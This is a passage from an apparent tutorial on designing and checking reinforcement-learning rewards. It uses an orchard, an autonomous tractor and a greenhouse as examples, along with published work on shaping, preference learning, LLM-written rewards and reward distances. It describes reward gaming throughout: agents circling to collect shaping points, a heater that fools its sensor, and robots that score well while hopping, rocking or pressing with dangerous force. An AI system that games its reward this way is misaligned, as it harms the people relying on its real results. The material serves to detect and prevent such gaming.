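| Heavy | 700 mm | 42 t | 80 kg | 10,940 | **11,340** | **11,500** |

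If the reward leaves out nitrate, heavy irrigation scores highest, with four times the pollution of moderate irrigation. Leaving out the cost of pumping, an ordinary expense, has the same effect. The nitrate price doesn't have to be exact, because moderate irrigation scores highest at any price between €2.50 and €93 per kilogram. Calculating that range is an easy way to learn which weights are worth debating.

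Discounting can also make irrigation look unprofitable when the reward for fruit comes only at harvest. Suppose 30 mm of water in spring costs €54 and adds half a tonne of fruit, worth €150, at a harvest 150 days later. With a daily discount factor of γ = 1, the irrigation is worthwhile. With γ = 0.99, the fruit is worth only €33 on the day of the decision, so the best policy is to skip the irrigation. Wu and colleagues used 0.99 with one algorithm and 0.98 with another, in seasons of about 160 days. On planting day, the harvest reward was therefore discounted to about 20% of its value with the first algorithm and 4% with the second. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists discounting among the causes of misaligned rewards.

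An irrigation season has a fixed end and few steps, so γ = 1 is feasible. Otherwise, designers can reward fruit growth as it happens, as in the tomato greenhouse studies. In the orchard, that means rewarding each rise in the predicted harvest and penalizing each fall, so the reward depends on the quality of the prediction.

### Reward shaping

A reward given only at the end of a task provides little feedback for training. An untrained tractor policy that steers at random may never reach the end of a row and so never receive the 200 points for arriving. *Reward shaping* adds extra reward along the way to guide learning, and the obvious choice is to reward progress.

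Suppose the tractor earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to the end of a 100-metre row, and loses nothing for moving away. Driving straight there earns 300 points, including the 200 for arriving. Driving in a circle with a radius of 5 metres earns about 10 points per lap, because the tractor gets about 10 metres closer on one half of the lap and loses no points for moving back on the other. A lap takes 11 seconds at 10 km/h, so circling for ten minutes earns about 530 points.

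In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. Abouelazm and colleagues later found the same mistake in driving rewards based on speed or distance travelled, which a car can collect while heading away from its destination. They recommend measuring progress along the planned route rather than in a straight line to the destination, which may run through buildings.

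In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, the *potential*, that scores how promising each state is. For the tractor, this could be the distance to the end of the row with a minus sign. Each step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

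$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate state's potential is added when the tractor enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so only the first and last terms remain. With γ = 1, driving in a full circle returns the tractor to the same potential and earns no net shaping reward. The starting term, Φ(s₀), does not depend on the policy, so if the final term is zero, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

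This guarantee has conditions:

- Φ depends only on the state, and not on the action that led there.
- The shaping formula uses the same γ as the return. Many programmers write Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and then train with γ = 0.99. That leaves a small payment for every step in a state with positive potential, so the policy can gain by lingering there.
- Φ is zero in every state that really ends the task, whether by success or failure. In a task that never ends, Φ must be bounded and γ below 1, so that the final term shrinks to nothing.

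The last condition is easy to miss. Suppose Φ is 100 minus the distance in metres to the end of the row, γ is 1, and the tractor hits a post 5 metres from the end, having collected 95 points of shaping. If the collision penalty is 50 points, crashing earns 45 points, while standing still at the start earns none. Setting Φ to zero at the crash removes the 95 points. If an episode stops only because training time ran out, the task hasn't ended, so Φ keeps its normal value and the algorithm adds its estimate of the remaining return.

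Since this type of shaping doesn't change the best policy, it can't repair a bad reward. If Φ is the value of the predicted harvest and γ is 0.99, the spring irrigation earns nearly €150 at once. The shaping term then subtracts €1.50 a day until the harvest. The discounted total is still €33, against a cost of €54, so the best policy still skips the irrigation. Shaping also wouldn't warm the greenhouse that has its thermometer beside the heating pipe.

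### Trial and error

Most people who design a reward adjust it until the result looks right. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience do the same.

The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The simulated agent had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four numbers: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise expresses the task exactly, and any of the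 available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping.

More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy fails at the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of them ranked how good each state is without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stay beside the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. Food may be nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39% chance of getting there without becoming thirsty.

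Participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retest every reward that participants had tried. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. With the DDQN algorithm, one person's discarded reward scored about 138,000 and their final one scored about 1,000.

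Their computer experiments show how strong this effect can be. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (correlations between 0.04 and 0.12). This matters to a team that tunes a reward for months and then switches to a newer algorithm.

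The percentages come from one toy problem and mostly student participants, so we can't infer from them how often greenhouse engineers make these mistakes. The grid was much simpler than a greenhouse, though, and the participants knew exactly what success meant.

There is also a good case for trial and error, because people can't foresee everything a reward will encourage, and a training run shows them some of it. All eight teams that described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* had tuned their rewards this way, and most working controllers were developed similarly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and acting cautiously in others. On this view, each revision of the reward adds evidence of what the designer wants.

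Revision works best when it exposes the reward to new situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that chooses the next test environment by how likely it is to reveal a flaw in the reward. One environment it chose was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the simulated car crashed. Choosing environments by a simple measure of difficulty would have missed some of the most useful ones because they looked easy.

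Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. The orchard team could keep the formula in euros as its fixed measure of success and change the training reward as often as it likes. This removes much of the danger, because an edit that only raises the training score no longer counts as an improvement. Training a controller on the final reward with a second algorithm would also show whether the reward depends on the first algorithm.

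### Learning a reward from people

Some qualities are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. An experienced driver, for example, can tell a tidy turn at the end of a row from a clumsy one. In *preference learning*, people watch pairs of short recordings and choose the better one in each pair, and a program fits a reward function to their choices.

The usual model is from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives the probability that a person prefers recording A to recording B as

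$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

R is the sum of the learned rewards over the recording. If both sums are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. The program, usually a neural network, adjusts the rewards to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

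Ranking a pair correctly by three points adds 0.05 to the loss, while ranking it wrongly by three points adds 3.05, so fitting mainly corrects the network's mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the fitted reward.

The model assumes that people add up what happens in each recording, share the same tastes, and make errors only because the two sums are close. A driver may instead prefer a recording that ends with the tractor lined up for the next row, even though the benefit comes after the recording stops. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that a poor model of how people choose can produce a poor reward. They tested in three studies whether designers could influence people's choices to fit the model better.

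Preferences also leave part of the reward undetermined. If all the recordings have the same length, subtracting 5 points from every step does not change the predicted preference probabilities. But it can change the behaviour a great deal, because the policy then loses fewer points by ending the episode early. The designers need to set the zero point themselves, for instance by deciding that a parked tractor earns nothing.

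Raters must also be able to see the outcome. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots for how well they completed their tasks. The ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's scores for simple robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 for robots that assist patients, where success can depend on contact force. Video doesn't show contact force or nitrate, so preferences are better suited to judging the smoothness of a turn than the effects of irrigation.

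*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from demonstrations. It looks for a reward that would explain why an expert acted as they did. A common version gives each possible trajectory τ the probability

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{R(\tau')}}$$

and adjusts R to make the expert's recordings as likely as possible. It is the Bradley-Terry model with the choice widened from two recordings to every trajectory the expert could have taken. (Random events such as weather need a more careful version.) The sum in the denominator is usually too large to compute, so the program alternates between training a policy on the current reward and changing the reward to favour the expert's behaviour over the policy's. This takes far more computing than fitting preferences.

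Inferring a reward from demonstrations means assuming that the expert acted nearly as well as possible, with the same information and options as the controller. Suppose a grower irrigates every Tuesday because that is when the canal company delivers water. Unless the program's inputs include the delivery schedule, it may learn a reward for irrigating on Tuesdays. Many rewards can also explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good.

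For a tractor, a more serious problem is that recordings of careful drivers contain no collisions with people. They show that the drivers keep away from people, but give little evidence of how much worse hitting someone is than crushing a row of plants. The learned penalty for a collision may therefore be almost arbitrary, so the designers should set it by hand and keep the separate brake.

### Rewards written by language models

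Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write rewards as program code. The best-known system, Eureka, gives the model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and then works in a loop:

1. The language model writes several candidate rewards.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one.
3. A metric scores the policies, and the program keeps the reward that produced the best policy.
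4. The model receives the score and a record of how each reward component changed during training, and revises the reward.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of this for a simulated robot that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors. The policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%, so a person who wrote only one plausible reward could have ended up with either the worst policy or the best.

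According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), Eureka's developers reported that its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of tasks in 29 simulated environments, with an average improvement of 52%. A similar system, Text2Reward, also revises its code in response to human comments. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that its rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks. Both systems were tested in simulation and had a ready-made measure of success for each task.

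Writing a reward is harder for real robots than for simulated ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recounts a test on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in which a policy trained with a Eureka reward developed only in simulation didn't walk at all on the real robot. Eureka's successor, DrEureka, prompts the language model to write a safe reward and to choose how much the simulator should vary conditions such as friction. The resulting policy reached 1.83 metres per second, against 1.32 for one trained with a reward designed by people. The first policy failed because of a gap between simulation and reality, which no score from the same simulator would have revealed.

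**The metric is the real specification.** The loop searches for

$$R^*=\arg\max_R\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\bigr]$$

where A(R) is the policy that training produces from reward R, and F is the metric that scores it. The loop throws away any reward that scores badly on F, however sensible its code looks. If the orchard team selects rewards by the grower's profit, F has no nitrate term. A candidate that includes nitrate leads to moderate irrigation and a profit of €11,190. One that omits it leads to heavy irrigation and €11,340, so the loop keeps the reward that pollutes. Asking the language model to protect the groundwater won't help while the metric rewards ignoring it.

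One robot task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* was to scratch a simulated patient's itch. A policy trained on an automatically written reward got at least 75% of the benchmark's reference score, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. On the benchmark's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies passed the 75% mark, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place, which confirms that the metric was faulty.

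Having a second model watch videos of the policy helps only modestly. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model to describe what is wrong with a robot's gait, and language models then use the description to revise the reward. People preferred its results to those of other methods in 51 to 63% of comparisons. The researchers also ran a trotting policy on a physical robot.

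But ROOT's own results cast doubt on the video scores. In the simulated trotting task, the video model gave ROOT's policy 4.67 out of 5 and a policy from an older method 4.61. A measure calculated from the simulator's data, which multiplies survival, speed, foot timing and smoothness, gave ROOT's policy 86.8% and the older method's 9.8%. Selecting policies by their video scores would barely distinguish the two.

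More rounds of revision don't fix a bad metric, and they bring diminishing returns even with a good one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that later rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms, and that only 4 of 30 design choices clearly helped. The paper predicts that stronger language models will widen the gap between scores and intentions unless the metric or the feedback covers how the robot does the task. This is a hypothesis, but it follows from how the loop works.

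A team that uses this method should therefore write F before the first run, as carefully as a hand-written reward and with a term for every harm. It should also keep at least one measure of the outcome out of the loop, so that the search can't select for it. Scoring the candidates on recordings of good and bad behaviour is an easy further check. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) did this with recordings of people operating a real robot by remote control, and its generated rewards scored the successful recording above the failed one about 96.5% of the time. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a related score that measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences. Neither test shows what a policy will do after training on the reward.

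### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ most in what they cost and in how easily someone else can inspect the result.

| Method | Main cost | Ease of inspection | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Expert time and repeated training runs | High, if the team publishes every term and weight | Missing outcomes, badly chosen weights, shaping that pays for circles, a reward that suits only one algorithm |
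| From preferences or demonstrations | People's time to compare or demonstrate, and heavy computing for demonstrations | Low, because the reward is usually a neural network | Outcomes that raters can't see, a wrong model of how people choose, guesses about situations missing from the data |
| With a language model | A full training run for every candidate, and a good metric | Fairly high, because people can read the code and compare versions | Flaws in the metric, dangerous behaviour that scores well, rewards that work only in the simulator |

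The loop requires a lot of computation. Five rounds of ten candidates take 50 training runs, or 200 million simulated steps if each run lasts four million steps, as in the tomato greenhouse study by van Laatum and colleagues. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids the inner training runs by having a language model rewrite the controller's code after each trial, but peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from long training.

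Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that no single method suits every application, and teams can combine methods. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses language models to propose requirements in temporal logic for a walking robot, and recordings of expert behaviour to set the numbers in those requirements and remove any that the experts broke. So far, the researchers have tested the resulting policies only in simulation.

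For the greenhouse and the tractor, it is sensible to write the reward terms for outcomes by hand, since most outcomes have prices or physical units, and to learn the terms for qualities such as a smooth turn from human preferences. A language model could then write only the potential Φ for shaping. If the program applies the shaping formula correctly, a poor Φ can slow training or make it fail, but it can't change which policy is best.

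## Checking a reward before training

A team can find many errors in a reward before training anything. The basic method is to write down a few good and bad trajectories, calculate the return of each, and check whether ranking them by return matches what people want. For a simple reward, a team can do this in a spreadsheet in an afternoon. The method works whether the reward came from an engineer, people's preferences or a language model.

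### Eight checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (W. Bradley Knox and colleagues) proposes eight checks for a reward function. Failing some of them proves that the reward is flawed, while failing others is a reason to look more closely.

| Check | What the team does | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Marks every term that rewards a way of driving instead of a result, and asks whether it uses a shaping method that is known to be safe | A flaw |
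| Preference order | Scores two trajectories when everyone agrees which is better | A flaw |
| Risk tolerance | Calculates the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | A flaw |
| Loopholes | Scores a trajectory that contains bad behaviour, and a copy without it | A flaw |
| Missing outcomes | Compares the reward's terms with the list of outcomes that matter | A warning |
| Double counting | Looks for two terms that measure the same outcome | A warning |
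| Trial and error | Asks whether anyone changed the reward just to make training go better | A warning |
| Incomplete description | Writes down the reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode | A warning |

A design choice that triggers a warning may be justified. The tractor's reward can leave out overturning if a separate speed cap prevents it. The orchard reward has two terms that depend on irrigation, but they don't count the same cost twice because water and pumping are billed separately. A reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs, however, would penalize a dented bumper twice.

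The loophole check normally starts from a trained policy's behavior, but a team can also do the check before training if it writes the bad trajectory itself.

### How published driving rewards did

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. Their rewards gave cars credit for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. One penalized changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the shaped rewards in detail and found no separate statement of the real objective for any of them.

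For nine of the rewards, they could calculate the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher score. They then calculated how often a car could crash before parking scored better than driving. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 still scored better than a parked one. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often still scored better than a parked one. One of the nine was for a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it. The calculations also leave out discounting, although nearly all the publications used it in training.

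These results describe research rewards published by 2021, and later reviews haven't repeated the calculation. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues found no other framework for validating driving rewards, and they consider these checks impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 publications that used the CARLA driving simulator. The most common reward terms were for collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre, so shaping is still widespread.

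In some recent rewards, too, the penalty for a crash is smaller than the bonus for arriving. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 50 for a collision. On those two terms alone, driving scores better than parking even if almost two trips in three end in a crash. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so driving scores better than parking until 62.5% of trips end in such a collision. It also deducts 15 for leaving the road, so that part of the reward does not favor swerving onto an empty verge over hitting a cyclist. These calculations ignore the rewards' other terms and any limits the researchers set outside the reward.

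A penalty's size can be hard to tell from the reward formula. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision replaces the return for a 3.2-second stretch of driving with −5 and cuts off all later reward. The effective penalty for a crash therefore depends on how much reward the car could still have earned.

### How much risk the tractor's reward allows

To illustrate the risk calculation with invented numbers, suppose the tractor earns 100 points for finishing a field, accumulated evenly along the way, and 0 for staying parked. A collision ends the job and subtracts 1,000 points, so a collision halfway through leaves the tractor with 50 − 1,000 = −950. This is less than the 0 it would get for staying parked, so the reward passes the preference check.

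Now suppose a share q of jobs ends in a collision halfway. Driving and parking score the same when

$$(1-q)\times 100+q\times(-950)=0,\qquad q=\frac{100}{1050}\approx 9.5\%$$

Below that rate, driving scores better. On a farm with 500 jobs a year, the limit is about 48 collisions. The break-even point where two options score the same is called an *indifference point*. For a finishing reward S and a collision penalty C, it is

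$$q=\frac{S}{C+S/2}$$

To bring the limit down to one collision in a million jobs, the penalty must be 100/0.000001 − 50, or about 100 million points.

Knox and colleagues convert the result into distance driven per collision, which is easier to compare with accident records. In this example, that distance is C/S times the length of a job. If the tractor drives 20 km per job, a penalty of 1,000 sets the limit at one collision every 200 km, and a penalty of 100 million sets it at one every 20 million km.

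The collision rate that a penalty allows also depends on the score for parking. If the reward subtracted 200 points for a day spent parked, the original penalty would allow collisions in 29% of jobs.

A trained policy may crash the tractor much less often than the indifference point if driving safely loses few points, so the indifference point isn't a forecast of the crash rate. Suppose slowing down near people loses 5 points because of the extra time. If that reduces the risk of a collision from 1% to 0.1%, it saves 9.45 points on average, so the best policy slows down. If the risk falls from 0.4% to 0.1%, slowing down saves only 3.15 points and the best policy keeps its speed. A team should run this calculation for each important choice the tractor faces, because most of them are between two ways of driving, not between driving and parking.

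### What a very large penalty does to training

A crash penalty of 100 million points would probably leave the tractor parked. A partly trained policy that crashes in one job out of 10,000 is already fairly good, but it averages about −9,900 points per job, while a parked tractor earns 0. Once training settles on parking, the policy gets no more practice at driving. *DriveMind* (2025) similarly reports that driving policies whose reward consisted only of a collision penalty learned to stand almost still. Another reward, with large safety penalties, led to overly cautious driving.

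The returns also become noisy. For a policy that crashes once in a million jobs, the standard deviation of the return is about 100,000 points, so measuring its average to within 10 points would take around 100 million jobs. Most training batches would contain no crash, and in a batch with one, the crash would outweigh everything else the policy could learn. Neural networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, which are spaced 8 apart near 100 million, so an estimate of that size can't represent the few points that a tidier turn is worth.

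Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that strict penalties can stop a policy from learning to drive. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the driving improves. Both methods help with the parked tractor, but neither reduces the number of jobs needed to measure a one-in-a-million risk.

This is a good reason to use a constraint, because the team can then write the limit directly, as at most one collision in a million jobs, and keep the reward for finishing a field at 100 points. But training still has to estimate the collision rate, which is infeasible for events this rare. It is more practical to constrain an event that happens often enough to count, such as passing within 3 metres of a person at more than walking speed, and to rely on the separate brake for the remaining risk.

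The brake also allows a smaller collision penalty. If it prevents 999 out of 1,000 collisions that the policy would otherwise cause, the policy on its own can be allowed one collision per 1,000 jobs, and a penalty of about 100,000 is enough. This assumes that the policy and the brake fail independently, which would not be true if dust blinded both sets of cameras.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

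The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC), which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced, turns the preference check into a score. A person says which trajectory is better in each of several pairs. The team then calculates the returns and counts how often the reward gives the same answer:

$$\sigma_{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only for the person. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

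In the example of the greenhouse with its sensor beside the heating pipe, a night of steady heating scores 20 points and a night of short pulses scores 36. Heating with the vents open incurs a penalty of 1 point a step, which cancels the point given for a warm sensor.

| The grower prefers | to | Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm greenhouse all night | No heating | 20 and 0 | Agreement |
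| Warm greenhouse all night | Warm greenhouse for half the night | 20 and 10 | Agreement |
| Warm greenhouse, vents shut | Warm greenhouse, vents open | 20 and 0 | Agreement |
| Warm greenhouse, vents open | No heating | 0 and 0 | Tie under the reward |
| Warm greenhouse all night | Short pulses, plants at 13 °C | 20 and 36 | Disagreement |

The score is (3 − 1)/√(5 × 4) = 0.45. If nobody had thought of the pulses, and the last row compared half a night of heating with none, the score would be 0.89, even though the reward would be just as bad.

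The score also gives every disagreement the same weight. In the driving example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a successful trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy with a 10% chance of crashing averages 4 points, so it scores better than parking, although most people would rather stay parked. The reward gets the other five comparisons right, so its TAC is 0.67, which looks decent even though the one mistake favors a dangerous policy. A team should therefore review each disagreement rather than only set a pass mark.

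Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its TAC score, and neither does potential-based shaping, as long as both trajectories in a pair start from the same state. The proof is for tasks that never end. People don't need to rank many trajectories. In a small grid task, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. The trajectories need to be varied, and the paper suggests collecting them from policies partly trained on different rewards.

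There is some evidence that TAC helps people write better rewards. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 11 practitioners with advanced degrees tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of the pairs. Everyone could see the return of both trajectories in each pair, but only six participants also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained policies on each person's final reward and ran 125 test landings. Policies from the TAC group landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other group. The TAC group also reported a lower mental workload.

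This large difference comes from a tiny study, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. With five people and an average of 20%, a standard error of 20 points is the largest possible. Allowing for rounding, it means that one person's reward worked every time and the other four never did. If a second person's reward had always worked, the group's average would have doubled. The p-value of 0.042 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. In an earlier study, also with 11 practitioners, participants chose the better of two ready-made rewards 65% of the time without TAC and 93% with it. TAC is worth using because it takes so little effort, but this evidence is too weak to expect it to triple a success rate.

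Tuning by hand was still slow, with an average of 44 adjustments in the TAC group. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed *Soft-TAC*, which trains a reward model to agree with people's choices. TAC itself changes in jumps, so ordinary training can't optimise it. Soft-TAC replaces the jumps with a smooth curve:

$$\mathcal{L}=1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\tanh\bigl(\alpha(G_1-G_2)\bigr)\bigr]$$

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second, and α sets how steep the curve is. When the model gets a pair badly wrong, the usual loss for learning from preferences still has a large gradient, whereas Soft-TAC's gradient is small, so the pair has little effect on training. With α = 1 and the preferred trajectory's return 3 points below the other's, Soft-TAC's gradient is about 1% of its maximum, compared with 95% for the usual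 loss.

This makes it less sensitive to careless answers. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Soft-TAC led to laps averaging 271 seconds, compared with 278 for the usual loss. On the landing task, Soft-TAC succeeded 70% of the time and the usual loss 50%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The task's standard reward succeeded every time.

Ignoring pairs that are hard to fit could be dangerous for the tractor. If most of the training pairs compare tidy and untidy turns, the only pair that shows a collision may fit worst. A team that uses Soft-TAC should look at every pair the model gets wrong. It should also keep some pairs out of training, because a high TAC on the training pairs is not an independent check.

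### Distances between rewards

A team that already has a reward it trusts can measure how far another reward is from that one. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because two rewards with very different values can still have the same best policy. For example, one might be in euros and the other in cents, or one might include potential-based shaping.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), removes these differences first. It converts each reward R into a standard form:

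$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

The small letters are the state, action and next state being scored. The capitals are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the team chooses. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the averages cancel it. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps, and turns it into a distance:

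$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.1 for rewards with a correlation of 0.98, and 1 for opposite rewards.

A reward comparison that ignores constant shifts can miss a penalty on every step, which can make crashing early score higher than continuing. Preference learning has the same problem. The team can avoid it by including the state after a crash in the comparison, with a reward of zero.

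The comparison also depends on the choice of sample. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC can evaluate a learned reward in situations unlike its training data, where its values are unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) shows that some shaping can remain after the conversion if the states before and after a step have different distributions.

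A small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee good behaviour, either. *STARC* (2023) calls a distance *sound* if a small value always limits how much a policy loses by being trained on the wrong reward, and proves that no distance of this type is sound. STARC distances are sound because they use the probabilities with which the system actually moves from state to state. They also ignore differences that average out over the possible next states, such as giving 1 point for certain or 2 points on a coin toss. The drawback is that the team needs to know those probabilities or estimate them from a simulator.

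All of these distances need a reference reward, and a team with a perfect reference could train on that instead. According to *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022), people have typically used EPIC to benchmark algorithms and evaluate learned rewards, where researchers know the right answer. The orchard team could also use EPIC to compare its training reward with its fixed reward in euros. If the distance jumps after an edit to the training reward, the edit did more than help learning. But if the fixed reward leaves out nitrate, a distance of zero would only show that the training reward leaves it out too.

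### Paired tests

A paired test scores a clean trajectory and a copy that differs only by one added violation. The reward must give the clean version a higher score. If it doesn't, the team knows which violation is responsible, which is harder to tell when two trajectories differ in many ways.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, did this for language-model agents that search for documents and answer questions with citations. One of their edits replaced a citation with a real document that the agent had never retrieved. For each pair they calculated the margin

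$$M=R(\text{edited})-R(\text{original})$$

and counted the test as failed if M was zero or more. A tie is a failure because it gives training no reason to avoid the violation. The original reward failed on 6.7% of 593 questions when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to eight edits. After they added a larger penalty for citing documents that the agent hadn't retrieved, it never failed.

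Some risk can remain even when testing finds no failures. If n independent cases produce no failures, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. This bound is 0.5% for 593 questions and 14% for 20 paired tests, and it applies only to cases like the ones sampled.

Adding even more penalties raised the failure rate to 3.4% of questions. The edit sometimes removed another fault already in the original answer, which cancelled the new penalty. The same could happen with a tractor. Suppose its reward subtracts 20 points for hard braking and 15 for passing close to a person. If the tractor brakes hard for someone in the clean trajectory, it loses 20 points. If it drives past them in the edited version, it loses only 15. Abouelazm and colleagues found two publications that penalized hard braking and noted the possible conflict with safety.

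Improving the reward didn't necessarily improve the agent's behavior. When Liu and colleagues trained agents on the improved reward, the agents didn't commit the violation less often in normal use. Only 18 of 58,368 training trajectories contained the violation, so the agents had little to learn from.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic audit like this for a physical controller, though Knox and colleagues suggested the basic comparison in 2021. The closest work is probably *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025), which uses tests on trajectories to build a reward rather than to check an existing one.

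Edits are harder to make in physical systems than in written answers, where a citation can be swapped without changing the rest. If a tractor doesn't brake, its position a second later is different too, so the team has to rerun the simulator from the same moment, with the same weather and the same person walking the same path, and change one action. Some tests are simpler. For the greenhouse, the team can copy a recorded night and lower the plants' temperature from 18 °C to 13 °C while leaving the sensor reading unchanged. Both versions get the same return, so the reward fails the test.

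### Loopholes nobody imagined

None of these checks can find a loophole that nobody thought to test for. The greenhouse reward fails the paired test only if someone suspects that the plants and the sensor might be at different temperatures. Reward distances also miss a loophole when the reference omits the same outcome. Varied trajectories from partly trained policies help find such loopholes. So do programs that search for dangerous traffic situations, which Abouelazm and colleagues suggest as a starting point for automatic checks.

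Even a careful team might write only 50 test nights by hand, while a policy can train on 38 years of simulated greenhouse operation, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores highest.

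## Watching for reward gaming during training

When a policy finds a loophole that nobody foresaw, its return keeps rising while the real results get worse. A team can detect this during training only if it records the results separately and has decided beforehand what counts as gaming. Researchers have proposed two formal definitions of gaming.

### Two definitions of gaming

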